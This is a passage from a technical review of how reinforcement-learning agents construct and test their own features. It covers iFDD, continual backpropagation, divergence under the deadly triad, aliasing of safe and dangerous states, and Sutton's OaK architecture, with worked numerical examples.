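The theorem also doesn't rule out adding many unnecessary features. n initial features can form up to 2ⁿ combinations, and in a random environment errors persist even when the estimates are correct. If errors alternate between +1 and −1, a candidate's total absolute error reaches 100 after 100 visits, although there is nothing left to learn. A second version, iFDD+, adds up the errors with their signs, so these would cancel, and divides by the square root of the number of visits. It performed as well as the original or better in four simulated tasks. In one task it needed less than half as many features, but in another about twice as many. Geramifard did not prove that iFDD+ converges.

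Computation grows with the number of initial features that are on at once, not with the total number of features. If k are on, tracking candidates takes about k² operations, and finding which conjunctions apply can take up to about k·2ᵏ. Geramifard's implementation needed less than 4 milliseconds per step.

The largest gain came in a simulated task where three drones had to keep watch on two targets without running out of fuel. The task had about 150 million combinations of state and action, and after 100,000 steps iFDD had earned more than 12 times as much reward as the next best method. Geramifard also compared iFDD with an agent that added the same number of conjunctions at random. Choosing conjunctions by error led to faster learning in all four tasks. In a block-stacking task, the random additions eventually made performance worse, so adding features doesn't always help.

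### Replacing the weakest units

Generate-and-test methods propose features, often at random, score how useful they have become, and replace the worst. The idea goes back at least to Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium of 1959. In 2013, Mahmood and Sutton applied it to neural networks with a single hidden layer. Each unit in a neural network computes a feature by combining its inputs using adjustable incoming weights, then passes the result on through outgoing weights. Backpropagation adjusts all these weights a little at a time to reduce the error, so ordinary training already changes the features.

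However, an agent can lose this ability to change. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk using PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the robot was failing in every episode, although the task had not changed. Most of the network's units had become dormant, so the agent had few useful features and little capacity to learn new ones.

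Dohare and colleagues addressed this with continual backpropagation, which adds a small amount of generate-and-test to ordinary training. After each update, every unit gets a new score:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 |h| (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

Here h is the unit's output and the w's are its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6. A unit with an output of 10 and one outgoing weight of 0.01 contributes 0.1, so it's a better candidate for removal. The score is a running average, so a brief drop in a unit's output is less likely to get it removed.

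Every so often, the algorithm takes the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. A new unit's score is also zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one image-recognition experiment, this period was 1,000 updates, and the algorithm replaced about one of the last layer's 512 units every 200 updates.

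With continual backpropagation, the walking robot kept improving throughout a 50-million-step experiment. Dohare and colleagues also added a slight penalty on large weights, because without it the reinforcement learning results depended heavily on the exact settings. The robot experiments therefore tested continual backpropagation and the penalty together.

The score may be high for a unit whose output is always 10, even though a constant would do the same job. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, therefore subtracts a unit's average output before scoring it. Its score also favours units with small incoming weights, which can change their function more quickly. When the method removes a unit, it transfers the unit's average contribution to a constant term so that the units it fed are less affected. For example, if the unit's output averages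 2 and its outgoing weight is 0.05, the constant increases by 0.1.

Features are also hard to rank because they work together. *Addressing Loss of Plasticity and Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2024) extends generate-and-test to score individual weights in any network structure, but it calculates each score as if all the other weights stayed the same. If two units carry the same information, each may look dispensable because the other is there, even though losing both would do damage.

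The right score also depends on the type of unit. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) examines continual backpropagation for robots that learn from a stream of experience. Its networks use tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. A unit stuck near either limit has an output of large magnitude, so the original formula would tend to protect it from replacement. The study instead gives higher scores to units that are further from their limits and can still change.

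### Why a new feature starts with no weight

The three-state chain from the first section shows how a new feature's starting weight can affect the agent's estimates. The agent's two features had the same values in A and B, so its estimates settled at 0.818 for both states, although the true values are 0.81 for A and 0.9 for B. The agent now adds a third feature that is 1 only in B, which lets it estimate the two states separately.

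If the new weight is zero, no estimate changes at first. If it is a random number, say 0.5, the estimate for B immediately jumps to 1.318. With a step size of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the next run goes as follows:

| Moment | A, zero weight | B, zero weight | A, random weight | B, random weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the addition | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Just after the addition | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 1.318 |
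| After the step from A to B | 0.777 | 0.777 | 1.002 | 1.502 |
| After the step from B to C | 0.839 | 0.900 | 0.701 | 0.900 |

Both versions estimate B correctly by the end of the run, but the random weight has also distorted the estimate for A. Bootstrapping copied B's false value back to A, and the correction then pushed A's estimate too low. With a smaller step size, the disturbance would last longer.

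The random weight could also affect what the agent does. On the step from A to B, the temporal-difference error is −0.08 with a zero weight and +0.37 with the random one. In an actor–critic agent, that positive error would make the action just taken more likely, even though nothing had changed except that the agent had added a feature.

The feature's weight can still move away from zero, because the feature is 1 in B and errors there adjust the weight. It reaches 0.061 after one run and approaches 0.09 if training continues. In a deep network, though, a new unit's incoming weights receive no training signal until at least one of its outgoing weights has moved away from zero, so for a short time the unit computes whatever its random incoming weights give.

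Zero is the right starting weight here because the old features stay on. In iFDD, the new feature's parents switch off, so its starting weight has to be the sum of their weights. When Hutter's agent splits a state, it can copy the old estimate to both halves. All of these rules preserve the current estimates, including any errors, and the agent then learns the new feature's value from experience.

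### Learning which predictions to use as features

Predictions can also serve as features. If an agent can't see the season but can predict how long until watering makes its crops grow, the prediction gives it information about the season. General value functions supply such predictions, but there are endless cumulants and policies to choose from.

An agent could generate these predictions at random and keep the ones it learns to make accurately. Kearney, Koop and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Should I Know?* that an accurate prediction may still be useless. For example, an agent may correctly predict that a lamp will stay on when this has no bearing on what it should do. They therefore adjust each prediction based on how it affects the part of the agent that learns to earn reward.

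Each prediction has adjustable numbers ω, called meta-weights, that define its cumulant and, in some experiments, its policy. At every step the agent makes its predictions, combines them with what it observes, and chooses an action by Q-learning. After receiving the reward, it calculates its temporal-difference error δ. It then works out how a small change in ω would change the squared error and moves ω in the direction that reduces it:

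ω ← ω − α ∇δ²

where the gradient is with respect to ω. The agent next updates its predictions under their new definitions and then updates its action values. All of this happens during a single stream of experience, without separate training runs to compare different predictions.

Kearney and colleagues first tested the method in Monsoon World, where the agent must water its field during a drought and leave it alone during a monsoon. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. The agent sees whether the crops have grown, but never the season. Without predictions, it earned about 0.5 per step, no better than chance. With two predictions it had defined itself, it performed about as well as an agent with hand-made inputs that captured the seasons. One run out of 30 stayed at 0.5.

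The second test, Frost Hollow, gave rewards much less often. The agent warms itself at a fire and earns 1 after collecting 12 units of heat, but a wind that blows at regular intervals takes all its heat unless it has reached shelter. In the last 1,000 steps of training, agents with a self-chosen prediction earned an average of 18.7 out of a possible 50, compared with 7 for agents without predictions and 3.3 for agents with a prediction chosen by experts. Each average is over 30 runs, and the gap between 18.7 and 7 is a little over twice its standard error.

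The experts had chosen to predict the wind, while the agent mostly learned to predict its own heat. Heat is related to both the reward and the wind, since an agent exposed to the wind should expect to lose heat. The experts' prediction had worked well in earlier experiments with a simpler kind of agent, so a feature's usefulness depends partly on the learner that uses it.

People still have to choose parts of the method, including how many predictions the agent makes and how far ahead they extend. The method also reduces the agent's prediction error, which doesn't necessarily increase its reward. An agent that never reaches the fire can correctly predict a return of zero, which leaves no error to drive a search for better features. Kearney and colleagues don't prove that the method converges, and they leave changing and more complex environments for later work.

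### Checking a feature before accepting it

*Beyond Predefined Learning Objects* (Su, 2026) tests a more cautious procedure, in which a robot gathers evidence about a feature before using it. A simulated robot must recognise bananas, apples, cups and bottles. It starts with only their shape and size, and can add colour, texture, position or weight. A reasoning module examines the recognition errors and suggests a feature, and the robot then collects more examples to check whether the feature helps.

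Su compared this with a robot that added features at random and another that kept the original two, running each 30 times:

| Method | Final accuracy | Rate of finding the useful feature | Useless features accepted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features only | 0.419 | 0 | 0 |
| Random additions | 0.704 | 0.633 | 1.833 |
| Suggest and check | 0.845 | 0.933 | 0.300 |

The differences between 0.633 and 0.933 and between 1.833 and 0.300 are therefore differences between two methods, not improvements by one robot over time. The cautious robot also had to collect more evidence than the one that added features at random. Random choice is a weak baseline, and checking each feature is fairly easy when there are only four candidates. The experiment involved no physical robot and no value function, so it supports checking features in general but doesn't show how well Su's procedure would work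 for an agent that learns from reward.

### Compute, guarantees and the need for reward

The four procedures designed for agents that learn continuously differ most in what they need before they can rank a feature:

| Method | Main computing cost | Guarantee | Need for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reinforcement learning | Rescoring the map after each proposed split or merge | None that the search finds the best map | Essential, because the score measures how well states explain rewards |
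| iFDD | Up to about k·2ᵏ operations per step with k initial features on | Best estimates the initial features allow, within a known factor, under a fixed policy that keeps revisiting every state | Needs prediction errors, which can come from reward or another cumulant |
| Continual backpropagation | Roughly one extra operation per weight at each update | None, but good results in long experiments | None in the score itself, although reward may train the weights |
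| Meta-gradient selection | Learning every prediction and calculating how its definition affects the error | None | Essential, because errors in predicting reward guide the choice |

An agent that rarely receives reward can still use continual backpropagation, or run iFDD on the errors of its other forecasts. It will keep features that help with those forecasts, even if they don't help with its main task. Hutter's method and meta-gradient selection tie features more closely to the main task, but they have little information for choosing features until reward arrives.

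Only iFDD has a proof that its estimates converge, and the proof doesn't cover off-policy learning, which an agent with many forecasts usually needs.

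## How self-chosen features fail and how to check them

With some features, the estimates an agent learns off-policy grow without limit. Other features give stable estimates but don't distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. The first failure eventually shows in the size of the estimates, but the second may not show in them at all.

### Estimates that grow without limit

In the two-state example from the first section, features of 1 and 2 give estimates of w and 2w, every reward is zero, and the correct weight is zero. Suppose that γ = 0.9, the step size is 0.1 and w starts at 1. If the agent updates w only when it moves from the first state to the second, each update is:

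δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

The weight is 2.2 after 10 updates, 47 after 50 and about 2,200 after 100. Each update moves the first estimate towards 0.9 times the second, but the second estimate shares the same weight and moves twice as far, so the gap widens. Sutton and Barto show that the weight grows by a factor of 1 + α(2γ − 1) per update for any step size α, so a smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it.

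On-policy learning would prevent this, because the agent would also learn from the step on which it left the second state. If that step leads to an exit, the error is 0 − 2w and the update multiplies w by 0.6. A full pass through both states then multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65. Off-policy, the agent may leave the second state by an action that the target policy would never take. The ratio π/b is then zero, so that step does not correct w.

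The correcting updates also have to come often enough. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) discusses a version in which the agent can stay in the second state for many steps. With the numbers above, each step spent there multiplies w by about 0.96. One such step per arrival leaves an overall factor of 1.04, so w still grows. Two steps bring the factor down to 0.995, so w shrinks.

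Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. Function approximation means estimating many values from fewer shared weights. If the two states had separate weights, the first estimate would settle at 0.9 times the second. Without bootstrapping, the agent would wait for the final return, which is 0, and each update would multiply w by 0.9. But an agent that makes many forecasts about a large world needs shared weights and off-policy learning, and it learns more slowly without bootstrapping.

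Hutter's map is relatively safe because it puts each history in exactly one state, so updating one state's estimate doesn't change the others. The danger comes from features that several states share to different degrees, as in most neural networks.

Weights can diverge even when an agent has plenty of features. Sutton and Barto describe a counterexample, published by Baird in 1995, with seven states and eight weights. Many different settings of the weights represent the true values exactly, yet the weights diverge at any positive step size. An agent that checked only whether its features could represent the true values would therefore miss the problem.

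A starting weight of zero would hide the fault. With w = 0, both estimates are correct, every error is zero, and w never moves. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a similar example in which zero is a "repelling equilibrium", meaning that the weight grows exponentially from any other starting point. In the example above, one stray reward of 0.01 would move w from 0 to 0.001, and 180 more updates would take it past 1,000. Starting a new feature with a weight of zero is still sensible, but the feature may be unstable even if its weight doesn't change at first.

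### Target networks and gradient corrections

Deep Q-learning, which learned to play many Atari video games, combines all three parts of the triad. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two additions made learning stable enough in practice, though they did not eliminate the instability. One is experience replay, in which the agent stores past steps and learns from them again later. The other is a target network, a copy of the value function that the agent uses for bootstrapping and refreshes only occasionally. Between refreshes the copy stays fixed, so raising an estimate can't also raise its target.

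Suppose the agent in the two-state example refreshes the copy every 100 updates. While the copy's weight is 1, the target is 0.9 × 2 × 1, so w settles very close to 1.8. After the next refresh w settles near 3.24, and after 1,000 updates it is about 357. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that target networks slow the divergence here but don't stop it.

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023) prove in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* that, under certain regularity conditions, a well-tuned copying frequency can guarantee convergence even for off-policy learning with neural networks. The two-state example diverges at every copying frequency, so it must violate those conditions.

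*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a provably stable version of linear Q-learning. It combines a target network with truncation, which cuts off estimates beyond a fixed limit, but stable estimates can still be wrong. If rewards could never exceed 1, a natural limit would be 10, the largest possible value at γ = 0.9. With that limit, w in the two-state example would settle at 9 instead of 0.

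Gradient-based corrections address the cause of the growth. The ordinary update treats its target as a fixed number, although changing w also changes the second state's estimate. A gradient method takes this side effect into account. In one version, which Sutton and Barto call TDC, the agent learns a second weight, v, that predicts the error δ from the feature. For a single feature with value x in the old state and x′ in the new one, and leaving out the off-policy ratio, which is 1 here, the update is:

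w ← w + α(δx − γx′xv)

In the example, v approaches 0.8w. Once it has caught up, the update becomes:

w ← w + 0.1(0.8w − 0.9 × 2 × 0.8w) = 0.936w

After 100 updates, w has fallen from 1 to about 0.0013. The correction roughly doubles the computation and adds a second step size to choose. It can also be slow. On Baird's counterexample, Sutton and Barto found the estimates still far from correct after 1,000 steps.

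Researchers have rarely used these corrections in deep networks, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) reports encouraging results. Replacing the critic's usual update in PPO with a gradient-corrected one did significantly better than PPO in two simulated robot tasks and about as well in two others. A second algorithm, which learns from each step as it arrives, did significantly better than a recent competing algorithm in all the simplified Atari games tested. These experiments measured reward, so they don't show how often the ordinary update would have diverged.

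### Impossible estimates as a warning

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often deep Q-learning becomes unstable. They trained it on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings and ran each combination three times. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could be larger than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that limit.

No run grew without bound, but plain Q-learning passed the limit in 61% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The rate depended on all three parts of the triad:

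| Change to plain Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap after ten steps instead of one | 94% | 21% |
| Use larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| Replay steps with large errors much more often | 52% | 77% |

Larger networks diverged more often in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments, although the researchers had expected them to diverge less because a more flexible network can keep its estimates more separate. The larger networks also earned the best scores, so an agent that keeps adding features may play better while becoming more likely to be unstable. Across all the experiments, impossible estimates tended to go with poor scores.

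Checking whether estimates exceed the limit takes little computation. At γ = 0.9 with rewards of at most 1, the limit is 10, and the second state's estimate in the two-state example passes it after 21 updates. Exceeding the limit doesn't prove that a feature is useless. When van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number to the two-state example, the estimates at first seemed to diverge but then settled at zero. An agent could therefore stop acting on the affected estimates while it keeps training them, since even a temporary error can lead to a harmful action.

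### One value for a safe state and a dangerous one

Suppose a delivery robot often comes to a bridge, which is icy on 5% of its visits. Crossing earns 10 if the bridge is clear and −100 if it is icy, because the robot falls. Going round always earns 2. The robot's features tell it that it has reached the bridge but not whether the temperature is below freezing, so crossing has one estimate for both cases:

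0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−100) = 4.5

This is more than 2, so the robot always crosses, and it falls on one visit in 20. If it could tell the cases apart, it would go round on icy days, never fall, and earn an average of 9.6.

The estimate of 4.5 is stable, well within any limit, and correct as an average. The robot's error is +5.5 on a clear day and −104.5 on an icy one, but these errors average to zero over many visits, so a check on the average error would not reveal a problem.

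Choosing features by how well they predict reward doesn't reliably prevent this. Until the first fall, every crossing has earned 10, so a separate state for icy days would not score better under Hutter's criterion. Even after a fall or two, the extra state may add more bits than it saves. If the harm falls on someone else and the reward leaves it out, the criterion will never separate icy days from the rest.

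The averaged value also shifts with how often each case occurs. If the bridge were icy on 20% of visits, crossing would be worth −12 on average, and the robot would go round even on clear days. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, show that a change in the agent's policy can have the same effect. In their example, the features merge two of four states. If the agent acts at random and knows only that it is in the merged state, one action appears to have a 50% chance of leading to a particular next state. If it also remembers where it was and what it did one step earlier, the result can be certain. The 50% depends partly on the agent's behaviour, so it can become wrong as the agent learns.

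One remedy is to train features on two tasks that don't involve reward. One network predicts the agent's action from the features of the states before and after it. Another uses the features to distinguish real pairs of successive states from false ones. In a small grid world that the agent saw as images, features learned this way worked as well as expert information about its position. The theory assumes that each observation contains enough information to identify the underlying state, which may not be true for a robot with no thermometer.

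### Measuring what the features have lost

Suppose now that the robot passes a thermometer at its depot, one step before the bridge, and that the bridge is icy exactly when the reading is below freezing. Its features include the reading at the depot but not at the bridge. With γ = 0.9 and a robot that always crosses, two ways of estimating the depot's value give very different answers:

| Reading at the depot | Estimate by bootstrapping from the bridge | Average of the actual returns |
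|---|---|---|
| Above freezing | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Below freezing | 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 | 0.9 × (−100) = −90 |

Bootstrapping loses the information in the reading because it uses the bridge's single averaged value, whereas the actual returns keep that information. In *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) use the difference between the two resulting value estimates to test whether the agent's state is missing information. They prove that the difference is zero whenever the current state contains everything from the agent's past that matters for the future. In a broad class of problems where the state lacks some of this information, the difference is almost always non-zero.

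The difference between two value estimates can guide learning as well as reveal a fault. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues trained agents with memory to make two such estimates and reduce the difference between them. On a set of difficult tasks, these agents often did significantly better than agents with a single estimate, and never did worse.

No test of this kind can find a difference that doesn't affect the agent's data. Sutton and Barto describe two environments, one with two states and one with three states, two of which look identical to the agent. Both environments produce the same sequences of observations and rewards with the same probabilities, so an agent could collect data forever without learning which one it was in. If the delivery robot had no thermometer and no other sign of frost, its falls would look random, and someone would have to give it a new sensor.

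### Adding a forecast of danger

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent features that predict how soon it will reach an unsafe state. A neural network called the steps-to-cost model produces them. After each episode, the method labels every visited state with the number of actions the agent took from there before reaching an unsafe state. If the agent reached none, the label is a fixed maximum called the safety horizon. The network learns to give each possible label a probability by reducing −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual label. The agent adds these probabilities to its other features.

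A full set of probabilities is more useful than an average. With a horizon of 10 steps, the model would learn that crossing the bridge leads to a fall within one step 5% of the time and is otherwise safe. The average label would be 9.55, which looks almost completely safe. If the model also receives the temperature, it can learn that nearly all the risk comes on freezing days. It therefore needs the agent's raw observations, because the features the agent has kept may no longer distinguish freezing days from other days.

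Mani and colleagues first tested whether such information would help. In a small grid world, an agent had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, which ended the episode with a penalty. The agent saw an image of one of four maps, chosen at random. With only this image, it soon gave low values to every action in every cell. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the 100-step limit, so it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal. A second agent also received its distance from the nearest water. It learned low values for cells beside the water and higher ones further away, explored more of the island, and found the best policy. The researchers supplied the correct distance, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could learn it.

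In the main experiments, agents learned the steps-to-cost model from their own experience while they learned the task. Mani and colleagues added it to four algorithms designed to limit harm. The results for one of them, constrained policy optimisation, are averages over five runs:

| Task | Performance without the model | Performance with it | Harm during training without it | Harm during training with it |
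|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | Return of 4,154 | 7,176 | Dropped 6,667 times | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate of 0.09 | 0.47 | Total collision cost of 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal past hazards | Return of 6.25 | 11.63 | Cost of 1.61 per 100 steps | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons in order | Return of 0.91 | 2.21 | Cost of 1.64 per 100 steps | 1.53 |

Performance improved greatly. Harm fell by more than a quarter in the first two tasks but only about 7% in the others. The other three algorithms also performed better and caused less harm on average in every task, but some of those differences were small. For one algorithm, the driving cost fell from 2,966 to 2,889, while results varied by several hundred from run to run.

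The agent still dropped the pen thousands of times, partly because the model learns what is dangerous from the agent's own failures. Some of that experience can come from another task. A model trained on the button task helped a new agent meet its safety limit sooner in the goal task.

Mani and colleagues also compared ways of describing danger. A single probability of failure under the current policy did not help, probably because the algorithm's own forecast of harm already included it. A separate probability of failure for each number of steps helped, most of all when the model learned from the agent's whole history instead of only its latest policy.

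The model can miss danger beyond its horizon. An agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state can no longer avoid that state, but the model may rate its position as safe because the end is so many steps away. The model also treats all unsafe states as equally bad. People still have to decide what counts as unsafe and give the agent a signal for it.

### Matching features to human concepts

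People could instead check whether the agent's features contain the distinctions they care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, set out four requirements. The features should capture everything relevant to the task and leave out what is irrelevant, people should be able to teach them with little effort, and people should be able to understand them. Bobu, Peng and colleagues measure the match between a robot's features φ_R and a person's concepts φ_H as follows:

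match = −(smallest total squared error when predicting φ_H from a weighted sum of φ_R) − λ × (number of robot features)

The penalty for each feature is λ. For the delivery robot, the human concept is 1 when the bridge is icy and 0 when it is clear. If the robot's only feature is 1 at the bridge in both cases, its best prediction is 0.5 each time. The total squared error is 0.25 + 0.25, so the match is −0.5 − λ. Adding a feature for freezing temperatures removes the error and changes the match to −2λ, which is higher if λ is below 0.5. The formula gives the icy bridge the same weight as the clear one, however rare ice is, so averaging doesn't hide a rare danger.

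Using the formula requires knowing the human concepts, and nobody can list every feature that matters. Someone who wants a robot to carry coffee may mention the angle of the mug but forget the laptop on the table. Bobu, Peng and colleagues accept this objection and note that a neural network can learn features without such a list, but it may then rely on coincidences in its training data that don't hold in a new setting. After reviewing more than 100 papers, they conclude that better-structured features improve the match but always require more human effort.

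One partial solution is to add missing concepts as they come up. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) describes a method in which a robot can detect from a person's corrections that its feature set is incomplete and ask for help. To teach it about the laptop, the person moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance. The robot only has to assume that the feature gets weaker along the way, so it doesn't need exact numbers. A movement through 10 positions gives it 45 pairs to compare.

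Rewards learned with these features usually worked better in new situations than rewards learned directly from raw data. Non-experts could teach useful features to a simulated arm, though the benefit was less clear when they taught every feature from scratch. The method depends on someone noticing that a feature is missing, and that person may not correct the robot until the cup is over the laptop.

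Features also determine how far an agent generalises from each correction. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, consider a robot whose owner penalises it for stealing candy. The robot should then also avoid similar actions that it has never tried. In a simplified case of their theory, the agent predicts the score y of a new action from two familiar ones:

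y = c(y₁ + y₂)/(s + p)

Here c is the similarity of the new action to each familiar one, p is the similarity between the two familiar ones, and s is an action's similarity to itself. Suppose the robot has received −1 for stealing candy and −1 for stealing a pen, with s = 1 and p = 0.5. If its features make stealing money similar to both, with c = 0.6, it predicts −0.8 for stealing money. If c is only 0.1, it predicts −0.13 and has little reason to avoid stealing money.

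Wynn and colleagues then tested agents on 50 actions described in text, using similarity judgements from different language models as the agents' fixed representations. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent chose from 10 of the actions and received a score based on people's moral judgements. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions and learned faster. However, the researchers had already chosen and described the actions, so the agents didn't have to discover which details mattered. An agent whose judgements closely match people's overall could also still make a dangerous mistake, such as treating an icy bridge and a clear one as the same.

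### A checklist of tests

An agent can run these tests before a new feature affects its behaviour by training the new weights in a copy of its value function while the old version still chooses actions. It should repeat the tests after any large change in policy, because divergence and averaging depend on which states the agent visits. If a feature fails, the agent can keep using its old ones. If those are unreliable too, it needs protection that doesn't depend on its estimates, such as a fallback policy or an impact penalty.

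In a linear value function, rewards don't affect whether the weights diverge. For the first test, the agent can therefore replay its experience with every reward set to zero. The correct estimates are then all zero, so any lasting growth is a fault.

| Test | Warning sign | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replay experience with zero rewards, starting from small non-zero weights | Estimates keep growing | Divergence under a different policy, or in parts of a neural network's range that the test didn't reach |
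| Compare every estimate with the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ | An estimate exceeds the limit | Wrong estimates within the limit |
| Compare bootstrapped estimates with averages of actual returns | A difference that remains after long training | Differences between states that don't affect the agent's observations |
| Sort prediction errors by each measurement that the features leave out | Errors that average zero overall but not within each group | Anything the agent has no sensor for |
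| Train a steps-to-cost model on raw observations and compare states with the same features | Very different forecasts of danger for states that the features merge | Dangers beyond the horizon, or that the agent has never met |
| Show people pairs of situations that the features treat as the same | People say that the difference matters | Differences that nobody thinks of, or pairs that nobody sees |

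## Turning features into the agent's own value functions

A feature that passes these tests can also become a goal. Suppose the delivery robot has a feature that is 1 at the loading dock and 0 everywhere else. The robot can learn an option for getting to the dock, then learn where that option ends and how much reward the robot collects on the way. After that, the robot can plan a delivery as if going to the dock were a single move. Each goal needs its own value function, so an agent with hundreds of useful features could end up with hundreds of value functions that nobody specified.

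### The steps of OaK

Sutton's OaK architecture, whose name stands for "options and knowledge", repeats this process indefinitely. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a talk abstract from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, divides it into five steps:

| Step | What the agent does | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Feature construction | Makes a new feature from existing ones | Combines "indoors" and "beside a ramp" into "at the dock" |
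| Subtask | Sets itself the goal of making the feature high | Aims to reach the dock |
| Option | Learns how to behave and when to stop | Learns a route that ends at the dock |
| Model | Learns where the option ends and what it earns on the way | Predicts arriving 12 steps later at no cost |
| Planning | Uses its models to improve its value estimates | Works out what a delivery through the dock is worth |

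All five steps run at the same time, while the agent acts. The agent makes subtasks only for the features it ranks highly, and it records how useful each feature, option and model has been so that it can drop the poor ones.

Several of these steps still lack reliable algorithms. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski (2022) set out twelve stages of research in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, with OaK as the eleventh. They considered the learning of value functions and policies the best understood part of an agent. They thought researchers knew least about how an agent should learn its own summary of what it has observed, which includes its features. They considered learning a model of a given option clear in principle but little explored, and found it unclear how to plan well in general when values are approximate, options vary in length and events are partly random.

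The main gap remained four years later. In a talk at MIT, Sutton said that OaK needs reliable continual learning and a way to generate new features from old ones, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He said "we don't have it yet" and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples. A network that keeps learning may forget what it knew, or lose its ability to learn, as the simulated walking robot did.

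Sutton thinks forgetting can be fixed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he proposes combining generate-and-test with a separate, learned step size for every weight. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. He also says he knows of no case in which an agent has learned a model and then planned with it. Javed, who founded Oak Lab with him, limits this claim to models built on abstractions the agent discovered itself.

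### A goal that still counts the reward

OaK's subtask step has a more precise proposal behind it. Sutton and colleagues define a reward-respecting subtask as one whose cumulant is the original reward and whose stopping value depends on the estimated value of the state where the option stops. To make a goal of feature i, the agent uses the stopping value

zᵢ(s) = w·x(s) − wᵢxᵢ(s) + w̄ᵢxᵢ(s)

The stopping value is the ordinary value estimate with the feature's current weight wᵢ replaced by the bonus weight w̄ᵢ, which is one of the highest values that wᵢ has had. The stopping value exceeds the ordinary estimate by (w̄ᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s), called the stopping bonus.

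For example, suppose the robot's dock feature has a weight of 2 today because few parcels are waiting, but its weight has been as high as 8 on busy days. A second feature equals 1 when the battery is charged and has a weight of 3.

| Where the robot stops | Ordinary estimate | Stopping value | Stopping bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the dock, charged | 2 + 3 = 5 | 8 + 3 = 11 | 6 |
| At the dock, not charged | 2 | 8 | 6 |
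| Elsewhere, charged | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The robot gets the bonus only at the dock, but its battery level still matters. Ignoring discounting, it will charge on the way if doing so loses less than 3 in reward. It will also avoid a route that loses more reward than the bonus adds.

Because the subtask uses a high past weight, the robot will already have an option for reaching the dock when the dock becomes valuable again on the next busy day, and planning can use that option at once. If the weight never changed, the robot could learn the dock's value once and would have nothing to replan. If the stopping value were the same as the ordinary estimate, the subtask would be almost the same as the main task, and the robot would probably learn nothing new from it.

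The agent can learn the option with an actor–critic method, using the general value function's error from the first section. The option stops wherever the stopping value is at least as high as the estimated value of continuing. Because the learning is off-policy, one stream of experience can train many options at once.

### Two rooms and a hallway

Sutton and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent starts in one room and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the other. Each step in a field of cells between the start and the hallway gives a reward of −1, and all other steps give 0. With γ = 0.99, the best route goes around the field and takes 18 steps. The reward arrives on the last step, so the route is worth 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.843.

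The subtask was to reach the hallway, with a bonus weight of 1. The main-task estimates were still zero, so stopping in the hallway was worth exactly 1. From random movement, the agent learned an option that goes around the field and reaches the hallway in 12 steps, which gives a subtask value of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.895. A comparison subtask ignores the real reward and instead gives a reward of −1 for every step. Its solution is the shortest path, which goes straight through the field.

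The agent then needs a model of each option. One part of the model predicts the reward along the way. The other predicts where the option will end, discounted by how long it takes. From the start, the roundabout option earns 0 and ends in the hallway after 12 steps, which gives a factor of 0.99¹², or 0.886. To plan, the agent calculates the following for every action and option, and takes the highest result as its new estimate for the state:

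reward on the way + discount for the time taken × value of the state where it ends

The hallway is six steps from the goal, so its value is 0.99⁵, or 0.951. Once the planner has this value, it can calculate the start's value in one step as 0 + 0.886 × 0.951 = 0.843. With only single moves, the planner would have to spread the value back from the hallway one cell at a time.

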